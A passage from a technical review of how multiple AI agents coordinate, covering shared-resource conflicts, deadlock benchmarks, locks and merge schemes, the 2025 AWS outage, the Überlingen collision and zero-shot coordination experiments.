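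The same reports help explain why the team was slightly faster, and no less accurate, without the protocol. The lead typically worked for another two minutes and twelve seconds after the member had finished, and spent part of that time reminding the member to mark tasks as done. Tambe's rule for STEAM would have discouraged such messages, because a lead that can already see the finished code gains little from a status report.

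### Faulty tasks and newer models

While testing a rival method, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Relic* that 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks don't measure what they should, often because the tests require something the description omits. For instance, one option is named "compress" in the description but "compression" in the test. The researchers classed 111 of the 183 tasks as definitely defective and most of the others as ambiguous. These faults lower the scores of single agents as well as pairs, so they probably don't explain most of the gap, although a few arise only when the two features are combined.

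Du and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks, both alone and in two kinds of pair. A single agent solved 26 tasks, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair using the researchers' own arrangement solved 28. That arrangement required the agents to review each other's changes, test the merged code and confirm that they were submitting the same version, which made their commitments checkable. The agents could also adopt lasting rules from past failures. The large gap between the pairs is good evidence that a better arrangement can recover the performance that an ordinary pair loses. The two-task lead over a single agent is too small to show that the pair was better, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the reviews from that of the rules.

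No one appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark with a model newer than GPT-5.5, so the size of the gap is unknown for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Results from other tests are mixed. *CoCoBench* (2026), which covers planning by embodied agents such as robots, found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable as teams grew from two to four, while weaker models declined more sharply. In *TeamBench* (2026), which gives each agent a separate role, using a team instead of a single agent raised the score by 20 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but by only 2.2 points for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7. Better models may both coordinate more reliably and gain less from working in a team.

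### A promise in the form of a test

CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) provides the most direct test of a checkable commitment. Two GPT-5.5 agents worked one after the other, with the second starting from the first one's finished code. The second agent often broke the first feature while adding its own, so the developers had the first agent write a small program to check whether its feature worked. The second agent had to keep that check passing.

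On a set of 14 closely connected tasks, the number solved rose from five to eight. In all three extra successes, the first feature survived the second agent's changes. But the developers had designed the remedy after studying failures on these same tasks. On another 14 tasks without this kind of failure, the number solved fell from nine to eight, and on a mixed set of ten it fell from five to four. Across all three sets, the total rose from 19 to 20 out of 38, with a single run of each. A runnable check seems to prevent the failure it tests for, but to slightly reduce the number of tasks solved where that failure wouldn't have happened.

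The commitment was easier to keep when the agents worked in sequence, because the second agent had real code to work from instead of a description of future code. When two agents worked at the same time and used similar checks to repair the merged result, they solved only three of the 14 connected tasks, compared with two without checks.

The developers also tried dividing the work before programming began. A planning agent split each task into parts that were meant to be independent and assigned different regions of the code to different agents. Twelve of the 14 merges still conflicted. The developers explain that a clean division requires knowing which lines each agent will change, and the agents only discover this as they write the code. An early commitment about who edits what can therefore fail here even if the agents are honest and careful.

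This is the best evidence in these experiments for committing late. The developers' next design deliberately committed late. Two agents worked in parallel, software tested whether their changes would merge, and the system then decided whether to keep both results or start again with the agents working in sequence. On all 20 benchmark tasks it started again in sequence, so the parallel attempt saved nothing. On a small job with separate parts, it kept the parallel results and finished in 4.1 seconds instead of 8.0.

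*Claim Plane* (2026) proposes a compromise in which coding agents declare their intended changes at the start, software enforces those declarations, and the permitted scope can change as the agents learn more. Its developers have planned a test on 30 pairs of *CooperBench* features but have not yet reported results.

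## Acting at the same time on shared resources

Agents can all do what they agreed to do and still spoil each other's work, because the result may depend on who acts first. When the shop's page agent saved its old copy of the settings file, it erased the server agent's correction. Programmers call this a lost update. Two agents start from the same version, and whichever saves last erases the other's change.

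Agents that never change the same file avoid lost updates, but they can still act on stale information. Suppose the page agent reads in the settings file that the address has a field named "postcode" and starts writing its page. Meanwhile, the server agent renames the field to "postal_code" in the file and in its own program. Neither agent has overwritten anything, but the new page uses a field that no longer exists.

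Deadlock is a standstill in which each agent waits for something another agent holds. For example, the server agent might reserve the customer database but need the settings file to finish, while the page agent has reserved the settings file and needs the database. Neither can finish, so neither releases what it has reserved.

Database designers have dealt with these faults for decades. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that language-model agents are more exposed to them because an agent may think for seconds or minutes between reading a file and acting on it, while the action takes milliseconds. Other agents can change the file several times while it thinks.

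### A fault without overlapping changes

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded such a fault on a live cluster, a group of computers that runs a company's services. A bad update had left three services running a faulty version, and a repair agent had to find and fix every affected service. A release agent had to prepare a "canary" for one of the three, a trial copy that would later receive a small share of real traffic. The whole sequence took about eight seconds:

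1. The repair agent listed the services and found three to fix.
2. The release agent looked up which version its service was running, which was still the faulty one.
3. The release agent created the canary from that version.
4. The repair agent fixed the three services on its list, which didn't include the canary.

Both agents reported success. The repair agent's final check listed the canary, but the agent judged it outside its task. The canary would not have triggered an alarm until the next release sent customers to it.

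The agents never changed the same service, so dividing the services between them would not have helped. The usual test of correctness is serializability, which requires the result to match what the agents would have produced by working one after another in some order. This result matches neither order. If the repair agent had gone first, the canary would have copied the fixed version, and if the release agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found four faulty services.

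Yang and colleagues believe that many failures attributed to poor communication are really of this kind. They cite results for a coding system called CAID, whose agents scored 63.3% with separate copies of the code and 55.5% with a shared copy. A single agent scored 57.2%, so the team did better than one agent only with separate copies. But Yang and colleagues go too far when they trace all of Cemri and colleagues' misalignment category to stale or inconsistent data, since the most common type of failure in that category can also occur when an agent works alone.

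### The dining philosophers

Edsger Dijkstra devised the standard illustration of deadlock in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, and puts them down only after eating.

Suppose every philosopher takes the left fork first and then the right. If they all get hungry at once, each takes the left fork and waits for the right one, which a neighbour is holding. Nobody can eat, so nobody puts a fork down. This is a circular wait, in which each person waits for the next and the last waits for the first.

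One remedy is to number the forks from 1 to 5 and have everyone take the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Ann sits between forks 1 and 2, Ben between 2 and 3, Cal between 3 and 4, Dee between 4 and 5, and Eve between 5 and 1. Suppose they all reach out together:

1. Ann takes fork 1, Ben 2, Cal 3 and Dee 4. Eve also has to start with fork 1, so she waits with empty hands.
2. Nobody has taken fork 5, so Dee takes it, eats, and puts down forks 4 and 5.
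3. Cal can now take fork 4 and eat, which frees fork 3 for Ben. Ben then frees fork 2 for Ann.
4. When Ann has eaten, Eve takes forks 1 and 5.

The rule prevents a circular wait no matter who reaches a fork first. In a circular wait, every philosopher would hold one fork and be waiting for a higher-numbered one. The fork numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and still return to the starting number, which is impossible.

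The same argument applies to other resources, as long as every agent reserves them in the same order. If the shop's agents always reserve the database before the settings file, an agent that holds the settings file either has the database already or doesn't need it, so it can finish and release the file.

### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) has language-model agents play the philosophers. At each step, an agent learns whether its two forks are free and chooses to take the left one, take the right one, release what it holds, or wait. Agents that have eaten release their forks automatically. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and each condition had 20 or 30 episodes. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covered three models, and a revision added two more and a player that moves at random. The table shows how often episodes with five philosophers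 ended in deadlock.

| Player | Acting at once | Acting at once, with one message per step | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 65% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 60% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 93.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 86.7% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13.3% | – | 0% |

When all the agents acted at once, four of the five models did clearly worse than random moves, while the gap for the fifth, GPT-5.2, could be due to chance. Copies of one model tend to reason alike and so reach for the same side, which random players seldom all do. In one episode with three philosophers, every GPT-5.2 agent saw two free forks and decided to take the right one first, reasoning that a consistent order would help. Each then held one fork and needed the one its neighbor held. A consistent order prevents this circle only if it is an order of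 the forks themselves, because "right first" puts every philosopher in the same position.

Letting agents send one message per step didn't reliably help because each agent sent its message at the same time as it moved. By the time its neighbours read the message, the agent had already acted.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks.

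| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% | 0.56 |
| A stated ordering rule | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

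The ordering rule was a slight variation on numbering the forks: even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first, and odd-numbered ones took the left fork first. All five can get stuck holding one fork each only if they all hold the fork on the same side, which the rule prevents.

### Whether the protocol decides

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the failure is "a property of the protocol around the model" and not a gap in capability. The evidence is strong for Gemini, where one extra paragraph of instructions reduced deadlock from 90% to 0%. With only 20 episodes, the true rate under the new instructions could still be as high as 16%, but the improvement is far too large to be chance.

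The evidence doesn't establish this as a general conclusion, because nobody tested the ordering rule or the extra rounds of messages on the other four models. Those models also had different deadlock rates under the same protocol, so the choice of model matters. Gemini was able to follow a stated rule at every step, but a weaker model might not be.

The larger table is poor evidence for either view. With ten philosophers, the deadlock rate for random players also fell, from 13.3% to zero, because a complete circle is less likely to form when more people have to join it.

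The benchmark's definition of deadlock also affects the comparison. It includes any episode in which nobody makes progress before time runs out, even if no circular wait formed. This explains why Claude Opus 4.5 appears to deadlock in 60% of episodes when the agents take turns. Its agents spent about 36% of their moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's, so the 60% rate mainly reflects excessive caution. In the February version, an episode also ended as soon as every philosopher held one fork, so the agents had no chance to put one down and recover.

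Like the coding agents in *CooperBench*, the philosophers often failed to do what they said they would. In the revised study, agents that exchanged messages followed through on 76.2% of their stated intentions. If each agent's reliability were independent of the others', a plan that required all five to follow through would succeed only about 26% of the time (0.762⁵). Three rounds of messages still prevented deadlock, probably because one agent's failure to follow through rarely leaves all five philosophers holding a fork on the same side.

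These results only partly support the claim about improvisation. A rule fixed in advance worked far better than leaving agents to choose without conferring. But agents that improvised a plan over three rounds of messages also avoided deadlock. Compared with agents using the ordering rule, they needed four to five times as many model calls and ate about a quarter fewer meals, although they shared the meals more evenly. Improvisation seems to have failed mainly when agents had to act before they could respond to each other.

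### Locks and version checks

Software can enforce some rules without relying on agents' promises. The simplest method is a lock, like the one that stops two members of a Claude Code team from claiming the same task. To guarantee serializability, an agent usually has to lock what it reads as well as what it changes, and keep the locks until its task is complete. Several agents can share a lock for reading, but an agent that wants to change the item must wait until no other agent has it locked.

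In the canary case, such locks could have kept the agents from acting on stale information but caused a deadlock. The repair agent's read lock on the list of services would stop the release agent from adding the canary, while the release agent's read lock on its service would stop the repair agent from fixing that service. Taking locks in a fixed order could prevent this, but an agent can follow that order only if it knows early enough which resources it will need. Agents often discover this only as they work, and they tend to read widely, for example by searching a whole codebase.

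A version check detects conflicts when an agent saves, without reserving the file beforehand. Suppose the page agent starts from version 7 of the settings file and the server agent saves version 8. When the page agent tries to save, the software rejects the change because it was based on version 7. The full form of this method, optimistic concurrency control, checks everything the agent read during the task. If any of it has changed, the agent discards its work and starts again. This assumes that redoing the work takes little time or compute and that the agent's changes can stay in a private copy until the check.

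Lyu and colleagues compared these methods on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same items. Without any control, agents passed only 13% of trials. With locks, they deadlocked 0.81 times per trial and worked only 1.04 times as fast as agents taking turns. With version checks, they restarted 0.95 times per trial, worked 0.93 times as fast as agents taking turns, and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Both methods therefore lost almost all the benefit of working in parallel. However, the workloads were chosen for their conflicts, and either method would interfere much less on jobs with little overlap.

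A concurrency control can also keep data consistent by discarding useful work. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports 900 sessions with GPT-4o, an old model. Agents worked with no control, with locks, or with snapshot isolation, where each agent works from a fixed copy and the software checks for conflicts before accepting its changes. In a task where one agent edited a text and another reviewed it, both controls rejected the reviewer's contribution in every session, after the model had already written the review. A developer who counted only conflicts would have seen a perfect result and missed the lost reviews.

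### Letting agents repair their own plans

An ordinary database program can't judge whether a conflict matters, so the database has to make it wait or start again. Language models often can, and Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, a layer of software between agents and their tools, to use this ability. For example, if one agent adds a line to a log file that another has already read, the second agent's plan is probably still sound.

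CoAgent ranks the agents before they start, and the final result must match what they would have produced by working in that order. They then work in parallel without waiting for one another. Each tool declares which items it reads and changes. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked agent, which decides whether its plan is affected and redoes only the necessary steps. In the canary case, if the repair agent were ranked first, the release agent would learn of the fix and only have to update the canary's version.

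Notices go only down the ranking, because notices in both directions could keep agents working forever. Suppose one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, while another must set *y* to half of *x*. If each recalculates whenever the other makes a change, both numbers keep shrinking and neither agent finishes. A fixed ranking prevents this loop, much as numbered forks prevent a circular wait. The first agent calculates once, the second recalculates from the new value, and both stop.

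When a higher-ranked agent changes an item that a lower-ranked agent has already changed, CoAgent undoes the earlier change, applies the new one, and then reapplies the earlier one so that the changes are in order of rank. This requires every tool to prepare a way to undo its action before it acts.

On the ten workloads, CoAgent's correctness was within 5% of that of agents taking turns, and its agents worked 1.4 times as fast and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Unlike a lock, CoAgent relies on the model's judgement to guarantee a correct result. In 5% of trials with the inexpensive model DeepSeek v4 flash, agents misjudged whether a notice mattered.

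### Actions that are hard to undo

The shop's new address system needs a new database format and a new web page to go live together. Two-phase commit is a protocol for this. In the first phase, a coordinator asks each participant to prepare its change and confirm that it can finish. In the second, the coordinator tells them all to proceed if every participant has confirmed, and otherwise to cancel. The protocol assumes that every participant can hold a change ready without making it visible, and that the coordinator stays available. If the coordinator fails, a participant that has confirmed can't safely decide alone and has to wait. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, rejected two-phase commit for their agents partly because of this risk.

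*Cordon* (2026) applies a similar sequence to an agent's task. While the agent works, the software records local changes that it can reverse and holds back changes that would affect the outside world. It then checks all the changes together, including whether the agent had authority to make them. If the check fails, the software reverses the local changes and blocks the external ones.

A saga, the method that Chang and Geng chose, lets each step take effect immediately but pairs it with a compensating action meant to undo it. Suppose an agent books a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne and a hotel in Cologne. If the last booking fails, the software cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. No resource stays locked for the whole job, but other agents can see and act on a half-finished trip. A compensating action also may not restore everything; for example,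 cancelling a hotel may incur a fee.

Some actions have no compensation. In a similar example in *Atomix* (2026), the agent ends by sending a confirmation email, which nobody can take back. Atomix therefore lets software decide when the effects of a group of actions can safely become permanent, and holds irreversible effects until then. CoAgent makes an agent wait to send an email or a payment until every higher-ranked agent has finished. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a whole task takes permanent effect only if it meets its conditions and breaks no rule that must always hold. Otherwise, the software reverses or compensates for what the agent did.

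Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems in March 2025. In one, a family planned a holiday dinner and the father's flight was three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised plan broke several stated constraints, leaving the oven unattended and allowing 30 minutes for a one-hour drive. SagaLLM stored the constraints outside the conversation and used separate agents with short contexts to check the plan against them. This case supports storing constraints separately, but it provides little evidence about compensating actions because the family had no bookings to cancel.

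### Merging without conflicts

Agents can avoid both locks and restarts if software can always combine their changes. A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) merges changes by fixed rules, so every copy of a document ends up identical regardless of the order in which changes arrive. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) used one to let up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents write small web applications together. One agent wrote an outline with unfinished tasks, and the others claimed and completed them.

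Across 600 runs on six applications, agents working in parallel took between 21.1% less and 39.4% more time than agents working in sequence. Every copy converged and no merge failed. But a CRDT guarantees only that every agent ends up with the same text, so the combined code may still define something twice or refer to something that no longer exists. Pugachev estimates from a manual check of 60 runs that 5–10% had such conflicts. The estimate is uncertain because the paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones.

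Much of the delay came from the agents writing more code. On the three applications where parallel work was slower, they wrote 82% to 189% more code than when they worked in sequence. The study didn't compare the CRDT with locks or another way of sharing the document, so it can't show which works best.

To claim a task, an agent writes its name beside the task, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If its name is still there, it starts work. Pugachev proves that only one agent can win, but the proof assumes that all copies of the entry agree by the second reading. Pugachev reports delays between copies of less than 10 milliseconds in the test system, but also gives a typical delay of 50 milliseconds and says that one update in twenty takes at least 200. If two agents claim a task at the same time and the updates are slow, each can find its own name and start work.

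### The AWS outage of October 2025

The same gap between a check and an action caused a major failure at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, in conventional automation that used no language models. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the failure of DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into network addresses.

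A program called the Planner regularly wrote new plans for which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these plans independently so that the system could survive the loss of one. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last plan applied. It then updated the service's entry points one by one. On 19 October 2025, two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

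1. The first Enactor checked its plan and began to apply it, but unusual delays forced it to retry several updates.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans everywhere and started a clean-up to delete plans that were much older.
4. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry point in the region. Its check was now out of date, and it replaced the new plan with its old one.
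5. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age, even though the main entry point was now using it. This removed every address for that entry point.
6. The deletion also left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

The first Enactor acted on stale information, so the second Enactor's update was lost. AWS had made each change to an entry point a single transaction, so no entry point could receive a mixture of two plans. But the Enactors compared the plans' ages outside that transaction. If the software had repeated the comparison inside the transaction, it would have rejected the old plan. The clean-up had a similar weakness, because it treated old plans as unused. If the clean-up had checked whether the plan was in use, the entry point would have had outdated addresses instead of none.

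The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause within an hour, and customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 a.m. Other services took much longer to recover. The AWS system that rents out virtual servers holds a lease on each physical machine. A lease is a lock that expires unless the system renews it, and many expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system had so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and they restored all the leases by 5:28 a.m. An expiry time frees a resource when its holder crashes, but the method works only if the holder can renew the lease within the time allowed.

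The disruption lasted more than 14 hours. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that those affected included the messaging service Signal, which was down for hours. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault and add further protections.

AWS had built this coordination infrastructure in advance, with independent copies, transactions and a version check, so the outage can't have been caused by improvised coordination. AWS says the interaction between the two Enactors was unlikely because they normally apply a plan quickly. Language-model agents regularly take minutes between reading and acting, so a single check at the start of a task would protect them even less.

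## Rules agreed in advance and rules improvised on the spot

The rule of taking the lower-numbered fork first works because every philosopher learns it before sitting down. Designers can settle much more than the order of forks in advance, and they have the most reason to do so when the agents will have little chance to communicate once they start.

### The locker-room agreement

In simulated robot football, a separate program controls each player. All 22 players share one channel, which carries few messages and loses some of them, and a player that stops to wait for an answer weakens its team. Before the match and at half-time, however, teammates can communicate without limit, and each player stores an identical copy of the rules they agree on then. *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (Stone and Veloso, 1999) introduced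 the term "locker-room agreement" for these rules.

The agreement defines roles, such as midfielder, which prescribe a player's behaviour either exactly or within limits. A formation is a set of roles, one for each player. The agreement specifies the team's first formation, who fills which role, and which events during play trigger a change of formation. It can also contain set-plays, which are joint plans for recurring situations. Each set-play has a condition that starts it, an action for every participant, and a condition for returning to normal play.

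Suppose a team has agreed to switch to an attacking formation if it is a goal behind with ten minutes left. Every player can see the score and the clock, so all eleven can switch at the same time without communicating. A trigger that depends on the ball's position is less reliable, because players see the pitch from different places and may disagree about whether the ball has reached that position.

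Stone and Veloso designed players that could tolerate disagreement. Each player can be certain only of its own role, so its behaviour doesn't rely on accurate information about the others. When players do exchange messages, they adopt whichever formation has the later time stamp. If the time stamps are equal, they choose between the formations using a ranking of roles agreed in advance.

Stone and Veloso were responding to the objection that plans fixed in advance are inflexible. Tambe's simulated helicopter pilots had run into this problem in situations that their coordination rules didn't cover. A locker-room agreement reduces the danger by fixing both the plan and how the team may change it. The team reached the semi-finals of the 1997 RoboCup, a tournament with 29 entrants, and outscored its opponents 67–9 over six games. That record also reflects how well the players passed and shot,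 so it shows only that a team can agree on rules in advance and still play well. The method also depends on one developer controlling the whole team.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Airliners apply the same idea to aircraft they have never encountered before. Each carries the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which queries nearby aircraft by radio and calculates every second the time until their closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the pilots of a possible conflict about 48 seconds before closest approach. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft will still pass too close in altitude, it issues an instruction to climb or descend.

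If both aircraft climbed, they could still collide. The two computers coordinate by radio so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". Where possible, they keep the flight paths from crossing, usually by sending the higher aircraft up. If both computers choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number reverses its choice. Each aircraft has its own number, so this rule always produces a decision without the pilots having to negotiate.

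### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet at night, under the control of a single air traffic controller in Zurich. They collided even though their collision-avoidance devices had worked as designed and issued opposite instructions. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the final minute. The times below count down to the collision.

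1. **50 seconds.** TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic.
2. **43 seconds.** The controller, who had noticed the conflict late, instructed the Tupolev to descend.
3. **36 seconds.** Just as he finished speaking, TCAS issued "climb" on the Tupolev and "descend" on the Boeing, which was about 50 feet lower. The Boeing's crew obeyed. On the Tupolev, the copilot called out the instruction to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.
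4. **29 seconds.** The controller repeated his instruction. He didn't know about the TCAS instructions, because no automatic link sent them to the ground.
5. **13 seconds.** The Boeing's crew reported its TCAS descent by radio. The controller was busy with another aircraft at a second workstation and didn't hear the report.
6. **0 seconds.** The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

If a crew flew opposite to its instruction, TCAS could reverse the instructions to both aircraft. One condition was that the aircraft already be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. These two aircraft descended at almost the same rate and stayed too close in altitude, so TCAS did not reverse its instructions.

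The two aircraft could have stayed apart if both crews had given priority to the same authority, whether TCAS or the controller. If both had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and, judging by the recorded altitudes, passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev.

The Tupolev's pilots could have used its operations manual to justify following either the controller or TCAS. One passage described keeping a lookout and following the controller's instructions as the most important way to avoid a collision. Another prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, and international procedures let pilots use their best judgement.

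The BFU concluded that TCAS must prevail. TCAS issues an instruction only when other safeguards have failed, there is no time to consult the controller, and the pilots have no better information. A crew that does the opposite of its instruction also defeats the coordination between the two aircraft, which the other crew is probably relying on.

A near-collision in January 2001 had already revealed this gap. Albright's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* describes how a trainee controller contradicted TCAS as two Japanese airliners approached each other. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an article on a commercial aviation site, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003 to give TCAS precedence. That was almost three years after the near-collision and 16 months after Überlingen.

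The accident is strong evidence that a protocol should specify which authority prevails, though a clear ranking might not have been enough. The Tupolev's pilots had never practised TCAS responses in a simulator. The BFU also blamed the Swiss air navigation company for allowing one controller to work alone at night.

A ranking of authorities matters only when more than one of them can give instructions about the same action. Nobody gives the dining philosophers orders, so numbered forks are enough for them. But suppose the shop's monitoring software restores the old server program when errors rise, while an orchestrator tells the page agent to publish the new page. Customers would then get a new page that the old server program can't support. The developers need to decide beforehand that a restoration overrides the orchestrator, and make sure the orchestrator is notified when one happens.

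### Joining a team without a rehearsal

Regulators can require every airliner to carry TCAS, but two agents from different companies may have no shared rules. In 2010, Stone and other researchers named this problem "ad hoc teamwork". *RecBayes* (2025) describes it as placing an agent among teammates that already work together. The new agent can't redesign its teammates or practise with them beforehand, so it has to infer from their behaviour what they are doing and how it can help.

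According to *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), researchers first gave agents new to a team fixed actions for particular situations, then moved to methods that learn to predict teammates' behavior from extensive past experience. Such experience is hard to collect in complex settings.

Language models may need less advance preparation to work with a new partner because they can interpret a short description of its behaviour. In *ReCollab*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) had a model watch partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and classify each one by type so that a newcomer to the team could adapt. Looking up examples of earlier play helped the newcomer adapt better across different kitchens. Someone still has to describe the types beforehand, and the newcomer needs time to watch before it can adapt.

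### The lever game

Zero-shot coordination is harder because the agents must succeed at their first meeting, without talking or practising beforehand. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the difficulty with a game. Two players each choose one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9.

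Developers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. One developer's agent might settle on the third lever and score 1 point every time it plays with its copy, while another developer's agent might settle on the seventh. Since the nine better levers differ only in position, two agents trained separately have a one-in-nine chance of matching and an expected score of 0.11 points.

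Other-Play prevents agents from relying on such arbitrary choices. During training, it randomly relabels the nine interchangeable levers for one player, so that one player's third lever might be the other's seventh. It doesn't relabel the tenth, because no other lever pays 0.9. If each player chooses the tenth lever with probability *q* and otherwise picks among the nine, their expected score is

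0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9.

The score is 0.11 with *q* = 0, 0.25 with *q* = 0.5, and 0.9 with *q* = 1. Training therefore leads both players to the tenth lever. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained this way scored 0.9 with unfamiliar partners trained the same way, while agents trained by self-play scored 1 with themselves and failed completely with unfamiliar partners.

The best choice with a stranger can be worse than the best choice with a known partner. But the argument assumes that both developers train with Other-Play and recognise the same symmetries, so they must agree on how to train instead of which lever to choose. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) notes that the original proof of optimality was informal and defines more precisely what it means to recommend a training method to players who share no labels.

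### What language models consider natural

Language models share labels because they all read descriptions in words. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps them coordinate. In one of its games, one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, must guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also withdraw for a small guaranteed reward.

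Suppose Alice uses the light, Bob guesses, and *p* is the chance that he reads the signal as she meant it. The signal is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10 points on average, while removing the wall is worth 5. The light is the better choice only if *p* is above 75%. Between strangers with no convention, *p* is 50%, so the light is worth 0 points on average.

The researchers told the models that they would be scored with unfamiliar partners, but many used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean cat and coordinated well with itself, though it acknowledged in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary. When GPT-5.2 played Bob, it decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Several other models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, which gave Bob no information.

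Pairing a model with a copy of itself did not guarantee coordination. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the prompt added that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise switched the light on for both animals. It acted as though it and its copy shared a convention, although they had not established one.

More capable models didn't reliably do better. The small models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think found the safe strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. The game is tiny, and most of the comparisons between different models come from ten episodes per pair. But the same kind of mistake also appeared in a simplified version of Hanabi,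 a cooperative card game, where a player often misread a partner's hint by assuming a convention the partner wasn't using.

Labels can also help agents coordinate. In one game, programs written by different models coordinated almost perfectly by matching A with 1 and C with 2. Traditional training methods can't use alphabetical order and settle for a safer, lower reward. But alphabetical order depends on the language, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English while "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German. Labels can compete with payoffs too. When one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another had a big red arrow, Gemini 3 Pro chose the higher-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

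### A shared paragraph of advice

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, a "coordination-friendly definition", and give it to all their agents. Their hand-written version tells an agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. To recognise such a convention, the agent asks whether it could replace the signal with another equally good one, or swap the players' roles.

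When the prompt included this text, the models consistently removed the wall. The text reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. A shorter version, which software found by trial and error, worked even better for Grok. It instructs agents to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations their partner might make.

The hand-written advice does not specify what the light means, so it can apply to games its writers have never seen. But in games where the players could have developed a convention as they went along, it made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option. For models that had to write a complete program before the game began, the advice improved coordination in only two games.

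This is encouraging evidence that a small shared agreement can help address the claimed lack of infrastructure. It is still difficult to get independent developers to adopt the same text, or at least compatible ones.

### Settling terms in the first message

Agents that can talk don't have to guess, provided that they discuss the right things early. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six grid mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the cells hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, but the researchers didn't prescribe a message format.

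Nearly every model did worse when paired with a copy of itself than when one agent received both maps. In one conversation, an agent gave each position as row then column, and its partner read it as column then row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which read the same either way, so the misunderstanding wasn't immediately obvious.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini could both solve mazes alone, but o3 did much better in pairs. In its first message, o3 set out a coordinate system, its starting position, the information it needed and the next step, while GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols meant. Across a larger sample, pairs that established more common ground tended to get further through the maze, even after the researchers controlled for differences between model families and mazes.

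Better evidence of cause and effect comes from a further test, in which a stronger model began the conversation and a weaker one took over after a few turns. This closed much of the gap, which suggests that the weaker model could follow a good arrangement even if it was poor at proposing one.

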